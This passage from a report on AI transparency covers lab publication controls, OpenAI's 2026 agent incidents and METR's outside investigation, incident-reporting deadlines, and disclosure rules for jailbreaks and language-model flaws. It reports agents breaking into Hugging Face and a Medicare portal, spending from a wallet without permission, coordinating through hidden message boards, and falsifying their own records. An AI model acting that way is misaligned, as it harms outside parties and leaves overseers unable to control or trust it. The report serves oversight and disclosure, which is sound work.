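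These reasons mostly justify removing a passage or waiting for a fix, and rarely justify blocking an entire paper. Embarrassment about a product is not one of these reasons, but the people who decide can cite a trade secret when they are really worried about embarrassment, and outsiders cannot tell the difference.

The approval requirement also hurts researchers' careers. Scientists get jobs largely on the strength of their papers, so a researcher whose work stays private has little to show the next employer. Some will avoid this problem by choosing uncontroversial subjects, which means the company has nothing to refuse and the experiments it would not welcome are never run.

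Companies with strict publication rules may lose staff. Nolan reported figures from the research firm Zeki Data showing that, among ten companies, DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26. Zeki's researchers suggested that tighter publication rules had made DeepMind less attractive. The figures can't separate that effect from others, and the current and former employees whom Nolan interviewed pointed to rivals' pay, valuable shares in other companies and low morale. Carlini clearly left over publication, but described being able to leave a job on such grounds as a privilege.

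### Papers that never appear

Blocking a paper can leave the public record permanently wrong, whereas delaying it leaves the record incomplete for a time. If a company's researchers run 20 safety tests on its models and get 12 favorable results and 8 unfavorable ones, the share of unfavorable results that outsiders see depends on which results the company delays or blocks.

| Company's decision | Favorable results public | Unfavorable results public | Unfavorable share |
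|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes everything | 12 | 8 | 40% |
| Delays the unfavorable results: first six months | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| Delays the unfavorable results: afterwards | 12 | 8 | 40% |
| Blocks six unfavorable results | 12 | 2 | 14% |
| Blocks half of each kind | 6 | 4 | 40% |

The last row has the fewest published results, but it shows the share accurately. Bias in the record comes from releasing favorable results more readily than unfavorable ones, not from secrecy itself. Even if every paper in the fourth row were honest and correct, a regulator who read them all would still badly underestimate the risk.

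DeepMind reportedly blocked two papers, one unfavorable to Google and the other to its main rival, which complicates the usual suspicion that a company suppresses only bad news about itself. Blocking both would treat the two companies equally, but it would also make chatbots in general look safer than they are.

Selective publication is much harder to measure than delay, because researchers can use a late paper's publication date to estimate how long it waited, but no audit of published studies can include a paper that was blocked. Medicine partly solves this problem by having researchers register clinical trials in public databases before they begin, so anyone can see which trials never reported results. AI companies have no comparable register of safety experiments.

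Outsiders therefore depend on authors to tell them about blocked work, and some authors have signed contracts that discourage them from doing so. *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (International Business Times, November 2026), citing the Washington Post, reported that some DeepMind employees in London had agreed not to criticize Google even after leaving. Google says that it doesn't enforce this against former employees and has changed the terms for new ones. Staff want it to delete the clause from existing contracts too. One of them, quoted in Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026), argued that even if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people."

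The clause concerns criticism in general, not the approval of papers, but revealing that Google had blocked an unflattering study would count as criticism. A researcher who did so could hardly be sure that a promise not to enforce the clause would be kept.

Each year, companies could publish how many papers staff submitted for approval, how many the company delayed or refused, and the general reasons, without revealing the papers' contents. They could also let authors disclose that a refused paper exists, much as Anthropic let METR disclose the redactions to its assessment.

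## OpenAI's agent incidents and the outside investigation

A company can also have a safety finding that nobody has written up as a paper. In 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, entered or misused computer systems without permission, and the public often learned of it months later. The way OpenAI reported misalignment, which here means a model acting against its developer's intentions, helps explain the delay. In a statement carried by Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had treated misalignment "largely as a research question". It had therefore reported such behavior in research publications, such as the documents that accompany a new model.

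### When each incident became known

Dashes in the table mark missing dates.

| Incident | Happened | OpenAI knew | Affected party told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents swap messages and reach the internet during training | May | One team, around May 26 | – | By August 26 |
| Agent enters an Australian Medicare data portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | By September 24 |
| Agent spends from a cryptocurrency wallet without permission | June 26 | September | – | By October 16 |
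| Agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI |
| AI grader tries to file false reports | October 6 | – | – | By October 16 |

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, detected the break-in itself. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) while it was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI staff to discover the next day that the company's agents were responsible. They told Hugging Face immediately and the public on July 21.

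The Medicare case went much more slowly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, and its security team had a record of it by August 12. Twenty-nine days later, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff noticed the email after almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. On September 24, ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported the prime minister's complaint that OpenAI had taken too long. That report came 97 days after the breach. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI had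 a record of the incident, at least 29 more passed before it emailed the agency, and the remaining 14 passed between the email and the report.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had published 19 cases by October 16. The earliest dated from January, but most were from May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. The October 6 case became public within ten days, so the delay for new incidents may be shrinking.

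OpenAI began disclosing agent incidents systematically under pressure. Reuters had revealed that a swarm of the company's agents took over a German wiki earlier in the year, and OpenAI confirmed it only afterwards. Nolan (2026) reported that unnamed employees had known about the takeover for weeks and that staff said they had been pressed to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressed them. On September 16, nine days after Nolan's article, the company released its first six reports under a new disclosure framework. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* says the framework covers unauthorized actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems.

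OpenAI said it had handled the Hugging Face attack with a traditional security playbook, which explains some of the difference in speed. But OpenAI could hardly have kept that attack secret, because Hugging Face had already announced it, whereas the Medicare portal's operators didn't know that anyone had gained access.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The most harmful delay may have been inside OpenAI. In May, during training, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving notes for one another on an internal software server. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the server as a message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access.

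On June 27 a security alert led responders to the same kind of activity in a test of hacking ability. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On July 5, after the server crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the server offline, and on July 6 the company reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server's software. Hacking tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response were not yet aware of the message board or its significance. On July 8 agents built a new message board, and by July 11 they were using it to attack Hugging Face.

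At least one team at OpenAI knew about the message board about 46 days before the attack. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. A warning that reached the right managers in June would probably have prevented more harm than a faster public report in August.

### METR's four weeks

METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, had been arguing for outside investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, it proposed that companies log incidents systematically and examine the most serious ones in depth. On July 29, a day after publishing the proposal, METR reached an agreement with OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

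The investigators were two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they worked.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 29 | Agreement on seven questions |
| July 30–31 | First visit to OpenAI |
| August 1–2 | First draft, OpenAI's feedback and a revision |
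| August 5–6 | Second visit |
| August 7–12 | OpenAI reviews the expanded draft and checks how complete the data is |
| August 15–16 | Third visit, with about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had |
| August 19–24 | Two further rounds of redactions and edits |
| August 26 | Publication, on the same day as OpenAI's own report |

The process took 28 days, and OpenAI spent about ten of them reviewing a draft. On August 3, METR had offered to finish sooner with the data it had, provided it could describe the gaps. OpenAI initially accepted but later supplied more data.

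The extra time greatly improved the report. OpenAI estimated that the transcripts available for the second draft covered roughly 30 percent of the relevant agent activity. The final set covered a bit over 90 percent of the activity on the main message board. The investigators did not learn until their third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records, which happened in about 7 percent of the transcripts. If METR had published in early August, the report would have been less complete and would have lacked this finding, one of its most worrying.

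METR had good access in some respects. It received about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' unedited reasoning, and its investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. It took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyze the material. The investigators could not run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, whose errors took time to catch.

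OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly everything METR reviewed dated from July 7 or later. The agreement also excluded the incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its response. METR therefore could not examine why the warnings in May and June had so little effect, and the main account of that failure is OpenAI's own report.

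### What OpenAI could remove

METR and OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, and that OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. They negotiated wording to mark the redactions, and METR put a statement at the top saying that, apart from the cuts it noted, OpenAI had removed "no additional information that was important to our conclusions."

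Some of OpenAI's cuts to METR's report were substantial. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the main model, which other developers would want so they could avoid producing a similar one. OpenAI's own report does say that it trained the model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

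OpenAI also commented on matters other than secrets, and METR changed the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with AI companies, and its wish not to discourage them from inviting investigators in future, also affected its judgment during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions.

METR has worked under both stricter and looser terms. When it evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published post, a condition METR said did not apply to its other reports. The terms of METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic protected METR's broadest conclusions from redaction, but Anthropic still cut most of the best evidence. METR's habit of publishing this information is valuable because readers need to know both what a company was allowed to cut and how much it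 did cut.

### Three dismissals

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

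The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI said about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher whose job includes talking to an outside evaluator can still reveal something the company hasn't cleared, and a company can enforce a confidentiality rule more strictly against people who annoy it. To judge, outsiders would need to know what the three shared, whether the rules allowed it, and how OpenAI had treated similar cases.

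Researchers often get around slow publication by telling colleagues elsewhere what they've found. The dismissals show that people who handle sensitive information can lose their jobs in a dispute over such contact, even when the recipient is an evaluator their employer works with. This will probably make others more careful. Nine OpenAI researchers had talked to METR during the Hugging Face investigation with the company's permission, so the case doesn't show that OpenAI forbids its staff to do so. It also doesn't show that the three people dismissed were trying to release a delayed finding.

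OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated January 12, 2026, encourages staff to report misconduct early, has a section on AI safety concerns, and lists retaliation among the things they can report. An internal report can get a problem fixed, but it doesn't inform other laboratories.

Informal sharing worked in the wiki case, where the press reported the incident before OpenAI confirmed it. But it depends on someone taking a personal risk, and it usually gives outsiders an account they can't check against the underlying records. METR's formal agreement took four weeks and produced evidence that anyone can cite.

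### Legal deadlines

Some governments now set time limits for reporting serious AI incidents. The European limits in the table come from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as described in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

| Rule | Time limit | Clock starts when the developer | Report goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority |
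| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | determines that an incident occurred | State officials |
| EU code of practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for other serious harm | becomes aware of it | AI Office and national authorities |

The New York starting point follows the governor's office's description of the law at its signing in December 2025.

If the Medicare breach had been reportable under these rules, OpenAI would have missed every deadline. Counting from August 12, the 72-hour deadline would have fallen on August 15 and the 15-day deadline on August 27, two weeks before the company wrote to Services Australia. But all three deadlines run only from when the developer learns of an incident, so none would have applied to the weeks before OpenAI found the breach. A short deadline could even discourage a company from looking hard for breaches. Better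 monitoring would help more than reporting deadlines in incidents like these. Similarly, faster journal publication would do little for studies that were already out of date when submitted.

A rule that measures time from "discovery" also has to specify whose discovery counts, because different people in a large company may recognize a problem at different times. One OpenAI team saw the message board in May, on-call staff dealt with it in June, and senior people did not grasp its importance in early July.

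Most of the incidents probably weren't reportable in California. SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require death or injury, one from tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and the other from loss of control of a model. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception doesn't count if the developer was running a test designed to provoke it.

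The Hugging Face attack might fit that last definition, because agents falsified some of their records during a test of hacking rather than deception. However, METR found that the falsifications were small experiments and that agents seldom seemed concerned with hiding from humans. The wiki incident almost certainly doesn't fit. A watchdog told Nolan that American transparency laws would not cover such events, and The Next Web found that the European code also doesn't cover misbehavior that causes no security breach or measurable harm.

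*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a broader definition that includes events that could have caused harm. It would cover many of OpenAI's 19 cases, and other developers can learn from near misses without harm having occurred. But a company that reviews billions of runs will find many minor violations, and officials could miss the serious ones among them.

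None of these rules requires a company to tell the public about an incident. California exempts the reports from public-records requests and provides for an annual summary with names removed, starting in 2027. OpenAI's voluntary disclosure page therefore gives other researchers information that these rules don't make public, though OpenAI chooses what to include.

### Details now or later

Three days after OpenAI's announcement in July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more information about the attack. OpenAI replied that it would publish a technical report after its review. Hugging Face's chief executive also wanted the details released for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

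OpenAI had a reasonable case for finishing its inquiry, because early accounts were wrong or incomplete. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) noted that people had previously believed one or two agents were responsible. Around the end of July, CTech, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI's review had found more incidents. A source described them as limited and believed that none of the agents involved had left the company's network. By August 12, OpenAI had a record of an agent inside an Australian government portal.

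Unfixed vulnerabilities are another good reason to delay publication. The agents had found previously unknown flaws in JFrog's software, which other organizations also use, and publishing a full description before JFrog had fixed them would have helped attackers. OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog and helped check the patches. In Australia, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. However, an unfixed flaw is a reason to tell the system's owner immediately, and OpenAI knew of the Medicare flaw for at least 29 days before telling the owner.

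The best argument for publishing quickly is that other companies run similar agents. METR reported that agents from other companies had also set up improvised message boards, and it had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. Laboratories training such agents in June would have benefited from a warning that agents meant to work alone were leaving one another messages on shared servers. They could have checked their own systems without knowing the technical details of any flaw.

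Hugging Face handled the conflict well. It announced the attack within days, said what it had not yet established, and left the technical account for later. OpenAI did much the same once it knew its agents were involved, publishing a notice on July 21 and a full report five weeks later. OpenAI could have handled the May incidents the same way.

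## Reporting flaws to AI companies: fixed deadlines and open-ended secrecy

When an outsider finds a flaw in a company's AI model, the company needs time to fix it and would often prefer to keep it secret. Software companies are in the same position, and over several decades security researchers worked out a compromise with them called coordinated disclosure, which gives the company time to fix a flaw before the researcher publishes it. AI companies accept this arrangement for some flaws. For jailbreaks of a model's safeguards, many companies have no proper reporting route, and others require whoever reports one to promise secrecy with no end date.

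### Deadlines in software security

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since its founding in 1988, according to its 2017 publication, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. It passes each report to the affected companies and later publishes a notice. This helps most when one flaw affects many companies' products, because the finder may not know all of those companies.

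In October 2000, *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000) announced that CERT/CC would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, even if no patch existed. CERT/CC's current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps this deadline, with exceptions. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using a flaw, and later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. It can also decline to handle a report. CERT/CC considers 45 days a tough deadline for a large organization and doubts that a shorter one would help. But it refuses to wait indefinitely for a fix, because in its experience people who see no responsible way to publish often publish on their own to force the vendor to act.

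Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. For more than a decade before that, Google's researchers had let vendors choose the publication date (Google Project Zero, 2019). Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. A vendor that chooses the date has little reason to hurry, since repairs take up engineers' time and customers don't know that anything is wrong. A deadline gives the vendor a reason, because both customers and attackers will learn about the flaw on day 90.

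The team has revised its rules several times:

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 2015 | A vendor that commits to a patch within 14 days after the deadline can have those days |
| 2020 | Project Zero publishes on day 90 even if the vendor fixes the flaw earlier |
| 2021 | It publishes 30 days after a fix, or on day 90 if there is none |
| 2025 | Within about a week of a report, it also names the vendor, the product and the deadline |

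The 2020 rule was supposed to make vendors fix flaws early, so that users would have the rest of the 90 days to install the patch. Willis (2021) reported no significant change in how fast vendors produced patches, so the team gave users a separate 30 days to install them. Willis expected to shorten both periods, probably to 84 and 28 days in 2022, but the team kept them at 90 and 30 in July 2025 (Willis, 2025).

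The 2025 change is the most useful one for AI safety because the public learns that a company has received a report of a flaw and can see how long the fix takes, while attackers get no technical information. Willis mainly wanted to alert companies that build their products on the vendor's software and have to pass the fix on to their own customers.

### How fast vendors fix flaws

Vendors usually meet Project Zero's deadline. By July 2025, the rules in force since February 2015 had covered 1,927 flaws. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them (85 percent) within 90 days and another 238 in the 14 extra days. Project Zero published the other 60 with no patch available. It extended the deadline itself in only ten cases, the longest being 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in computer processors.

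Vendors also got faster at fixing flaws, taking an average of 67 days for those reported in 2019 and 52 days for those reported in 2021 (Schoen, 2022). Over the three years, the average was 25 days for Linux, 44 for Google, 69 for Apple and 83 for Microsoft. Schoen warns that the samples are small and that vendors may handle Project Zero's reports unusually quickly because they trust the team and know it will publish. The deadline is meant to speed up fixes by making vendors expect publication, but an unknown researcher with the same deadline might wait longer because vendors have less reason to trust them.

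Economists have compared flaws that became public with flaws that stayed private. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that publication made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. An earlier version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), estimated that immediate publication brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Both studies measured the effect of publication rather than of a threat to publish later, but a vendor that works faster after publication also has good reason to work faster before a known publication date.

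### Two flaws in language models

Researchers applied the software rules to language models in 2023 and 2024, in two cases involving Nicholas Carlini, then at Google. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got ChatGPT to reproduce text it had memorized in training. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) showed that paying customers could recover one layer of a company's private model.

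| Step | Training data from ChatGPT | Part of a production model |
|---|---|---|
| First noticed | July 11, 2023 | 2020, but with no known use until October 2023 |
| Confirmed | July 31, 2023 | November 2023 |
| Reported | August 30, 2023 | December 2023 |
| Fixed | By publication | By publication |
| Published | November 28, 2023 | March 2024 |

The dates for the ChatGPT flaw come from the team's post *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*. Most of the dates for the other flaw come from a post on *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Neither team gave the exact day of a fix.

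The team published the ChatGPT flaw 140 days after seeing the first odd output. The embargo took up 90 of those days, and the team spent the other 50 working out what it had found and drafting the paper. In the second case, the researchers waited about three months to publish after notifying the companies. They also sent advance copies to companies that might be affected, even where they could not confirm that the attack worked. After the warning, Google and OpenAI both added defenses that blocked the attack or made it more expensive, according to the conference version of *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*.

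OpenAI only partly fixed the flaw in ChatGPT. Just after publication, 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* reported that OpenAI had patched the flaw and that the outlet could not repeat the attack. But The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* reported that its writer could still make the attack work on a Microsoft-hosted version of the model. The researchers had warned that blocking their particular prompt would be easy but would not fix the underlying problem, which is that the model memorizes training data and can be made to release it. Ninety days was enough time to stop one attack, but not to retrain the industry's models.

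The flaws were less secret during the embargoes than they appeared, because other people came across both before publication. In early August 2023, several researchers independently noticed ChatGPT's strange behavior, and at least one posted about it, though none realized that the output was training data. Finlayson and colleagues discovered the second flaw at about the same time as Carlini's team.

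These papers also fit a claim by a person close to Google DeepMind that the company publishes security flaws after giving the maker a chance to fix them. Seven of the ChatGPT paper's ten authors had Google DeepMind affiliations, and the paper embarrassed the company's main rival. However, both papers predate the publication rules that the Financial Times described in 2025.

### Jailbreaks and silence without an end date

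A researcher who finds a jailbreak today usually gets worse terms than Nasr and colleagues did. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the situation in August 2026. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave's nonprofit FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release. Both have reported jailbreaks to companies and been frustrated by the response, so they aren't neutral, but they quote the companies' terms directly.

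OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Each runs a bounty program that pays outsiders for finding ways to get its models to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must be accepted into the program and sign an NDA. Anthropic's NDA forbids participants to reveal any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent. OpenAI's covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications.

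Open-ended secrecy terms remove the fixed deadline that gives a company a reason to act under coordinated disclosure. An OpenAI or Anthropic employee may well fix a dangerous jailbreak quickly out of conscience or professional pride, but the researcher has no recourse if nobody does. The companies also grade the severity of each report themselves, usually by criteria the researcher can't see. They like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a motive to grade a successful attack as minor.

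The NDAs cause a further problem when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether a participant may warn the other companies. If the NDA forbids this, a researcher who reports a jailbreak to OpenAI could break a contract by telling Google that Gemini has the same weakness. CERT/CC exists largely to handle flaws that affect several companies' products.

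Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. SpaceXAI directs jailbreak reports to a safety email address instead. Barton-Cooper wrote to that address in October 2025 about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request, and attached redacted evidence that the company's model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. More than nine months later, the only response had been an automatic reply.

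Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence, because acknowledging a report creates a record that a victim's lawyers could later use. That is plausible, but a researcher can't tell from one unanswered email whether the company is being legally cautious or has too few staff to reply.

Google defends its policy by arguing that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so a program built for software bugs is unsuited to them. It asks people to use the reporting buttons inside its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defenses can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. When they tried the buttons, they could flag a bad answer but not explain the method that had produced it, and they received no acknowledgment.

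Google is partly right. The ChatGPT case shows that a company can block one attack in weeks without fixing the underlying weakness, so researchers who have to wait for a fix before publishing may never be able to publish. That is a reason to set a deadline that doesn't depend on a complete fix. But the difficulty of fixing these weaknesses doesn't justify making a researcher submit a detailed report about chemical weapons through a thumbs-down button.

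The gap extends beyond the largest developers. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36 percent had no public channel for reporting any kind of flaw. Only 18 percent mentioned AI-specific problems in their policies. Vendors treated model extraction, the kind of flaw in Carlini's 2024 case, as eligible 90 percent of the time, but jailbreaks only 27 percent of the time.

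The 36 percent figure overstates the problem among companies that build models. Only 8 percent of them lacked a channel, compared with 68 percent of vendors of data science and machine-learning platforms, whose products are often harder for attackers to reach. Policies that mentioned AI were more likely to promise researchers protection from legal action (67 percent, against 18 percent of the others). That protection matters for jailbreaks because a researcher who tries to get harmful answers out of a model is usually violating its terms of use.

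### Anthropic's open program for Fable 5

Anthropic offers much better terms for jailbreaks that help with hacking. In 2026 the US government reportedly had Claude Fable 5 suspended within days of its launch because of such a jailbreak. Anthropic then set up a reporting program for cyber jailbreaks of that model. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA, tell other affected companies, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. The program pays nothing. Anthropic also published a severity scale for these jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

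Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programs to outside pressure, not the severity of the risk. The timing supports them, but the programs may instead differ because some information stays dangerous longer. Instructions for a chemical weapon remain dangerous after Anthropic has fixed the jailbreak that produced them, whereas most hacking advice loses much of its value once the targeted software is patched. A weapons jailbreak that no longer works on Claude may also work on an older model with public weights, which nobody can patch.

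This is a good argument for keeping the prompts and answers secret, perhaps forever, but not for hiding that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was or how many weeks the company took to fix it. Project Zero's weekly announcements show that a finder can reveal such facts without helping attackers.

Anthropic has loosened confidentiality terms elsewhere too. Project Glasswing gave selected organizations early use of Anthropic's Mythos model to find software flaws, but they originally had to keep their findings inside the program. In May 2026 Anthropic allowed them to share findings with regulators, software maintainers and the public if they followed responsible disclosure standards, as Quartz (2026) reported.

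### When the AI company is the finder

AI companies now use their models to find large numbers of flaws in other people's software, so they also write disclosure rules as finders. Anthropic's are strict. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of sharing details after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, or once a patch is out if that is sooner. A maintainer who is making progress can get 14 more days. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator, and it will publish when the time runs out. Full technical details generally wait until 30 days after a patch. The new targets apply to flaws that Anthropic reports from January 1, 2027, and until then the deadline is 90 days.

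OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed timelines. OpenAI usually waits for the maker's consent before publishing, but it may go ahead without it if the maker is unresponsive or has not acted diligently.

| Rules | When the finder may publish | If the maker does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days after the report | CERT/CC publishes |
| Project Zero | 30 days after a fix, or on day 90 | Project Zero publishes |
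| Anthropic as finder, from 2027 | After 30 or 45 days, or once a patch is out | Anthropic publishes |
| OpenAI as finder | Usually with the maker's consent | OpenAI may publish |
| OpenAI and Anthropic weapons bounties | With the company's consent | The researcher stays silent |

Both companies reserve a right to publish that they deny to researchers in their bounty programs. The dangers differ, since a weapons jailbreak could help someone build a chemical weapon and a software bug rarely would. But the companies' own policies accept that a software maker may ignore a report, and that whoever found the flaw then needs some recourse. A researcher who reports a weapons jailbreak may also be ignored, but has no such recourse.

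Anthropic's deadlines may be hard to apply. By November 2, it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them and patched 629, or about one in eight (Anthropic, 2026). Many of the reports may be recent, so the share will probably rise, but it is far below the 85 percent that vendors fix within Project Zero's 90 days. A deadline works by making a vendor move engineers from other tasks, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers and have no other engineers to move. Anthropic says it limits its reports to a pace that maintainers can sustain, which probably matters more for these projects than the length of the deadline.

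### When others can find the same flaw

Embargoes rest on the assumption that few other people know about a flaw. AI tools weaken this assumption because anyone with access to the same model can ask it to search the same code. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for several large open-source projects, raised the problem on the open-source security mailing list oss-security in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026). Stanley was overwhelmed by reports from people using language models, and was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw found this way and to stop handling such flaws under embargo.

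Bachmeyer agreed in the same thread that maintainers should treat these flaws as already public, since a model that finds a bug for a well-meaning researcher can also find it for a criminal. Allard quoted another participant, Willy Tarreau, who argued that embargoes now harm security because they leave users exposed while maintainers wait. Three weeks later, Coopersmith wrote that the maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several widely used programs for looking up internet addresses seemed to have reached similar conclusions.

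Dahlman disagreed, arguing that the cost of finding a flaw matters because a bug that a small model finds on a home computer is much easier to rediscover than one that took Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars of computing. Dahlman also argued that dropping the embargo doesn't produce a patch any sooner and can slow down fixes overall, because it forces maintainers to interrupt other work for an emergency. Stanley answered a related complaint by pointing out that the projects already limited embargoes to 90 days and that their procedures were still overloaded.

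Some invented numbers show how much rediscovery matters. Suppose that in any month there is a 10 percent chance that someone else finds a given flaw. Over a three-month embargo, the chance is

1 − 0.9³ = 27 percent

If AI tools raise the monthly chance that an attacker finds the flaw to 50 percent, the chance is 88 percent over a three-month embargo and still half over a one-month embargo. Once an attacker has found the flaw, the embargo mainly keeps it from users who might have protected themselves. This supports shorter deadlines, such as Anthropic's 30 days, but only if maintainers can produce a patch in that time. If they can't, the case for a shorter deadline depends on whether users could act on an early warning, for example by switching off the affected feature.

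Jailbreaks seem easy to rediscover. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many harmful requests in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple techniques that were already public. An NDA on one such method therefore provides limited protection, which shrinks over time.

The case for public disclosure is weaker for jailbreaks than for software flaws. Project Zero argues that publishing an unpatched software flaw rarely helps attackers, because building an attack usually takes several flaws and a lot of extra work. A jailbreak can be a complete attack that anyone can copy and paste. Ordinary users also can't protect themselves from other people's use of a jailbroken model, since only the company can change the model's safeguards. Other developers, however, could use the details to test their own models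 the same day. An embargo on jailbreaks should therefore let researchers tell these developers immediately, which the current NDAs discourage.

### Narrower NDAs, a clearinghouse and FLARE-AI

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that companies narrow their NDAs to cover only full prompts and harmful outputs. Researchers could describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed, and could tell governments and other affected developers about the flaw. The companies would also publish their grading criteria, allow appeals to an independent expert, and accept reports all year. Any company could make these changes on its own, and Anthropic's program for Fable 5 shows that at least one company can accept most of them.

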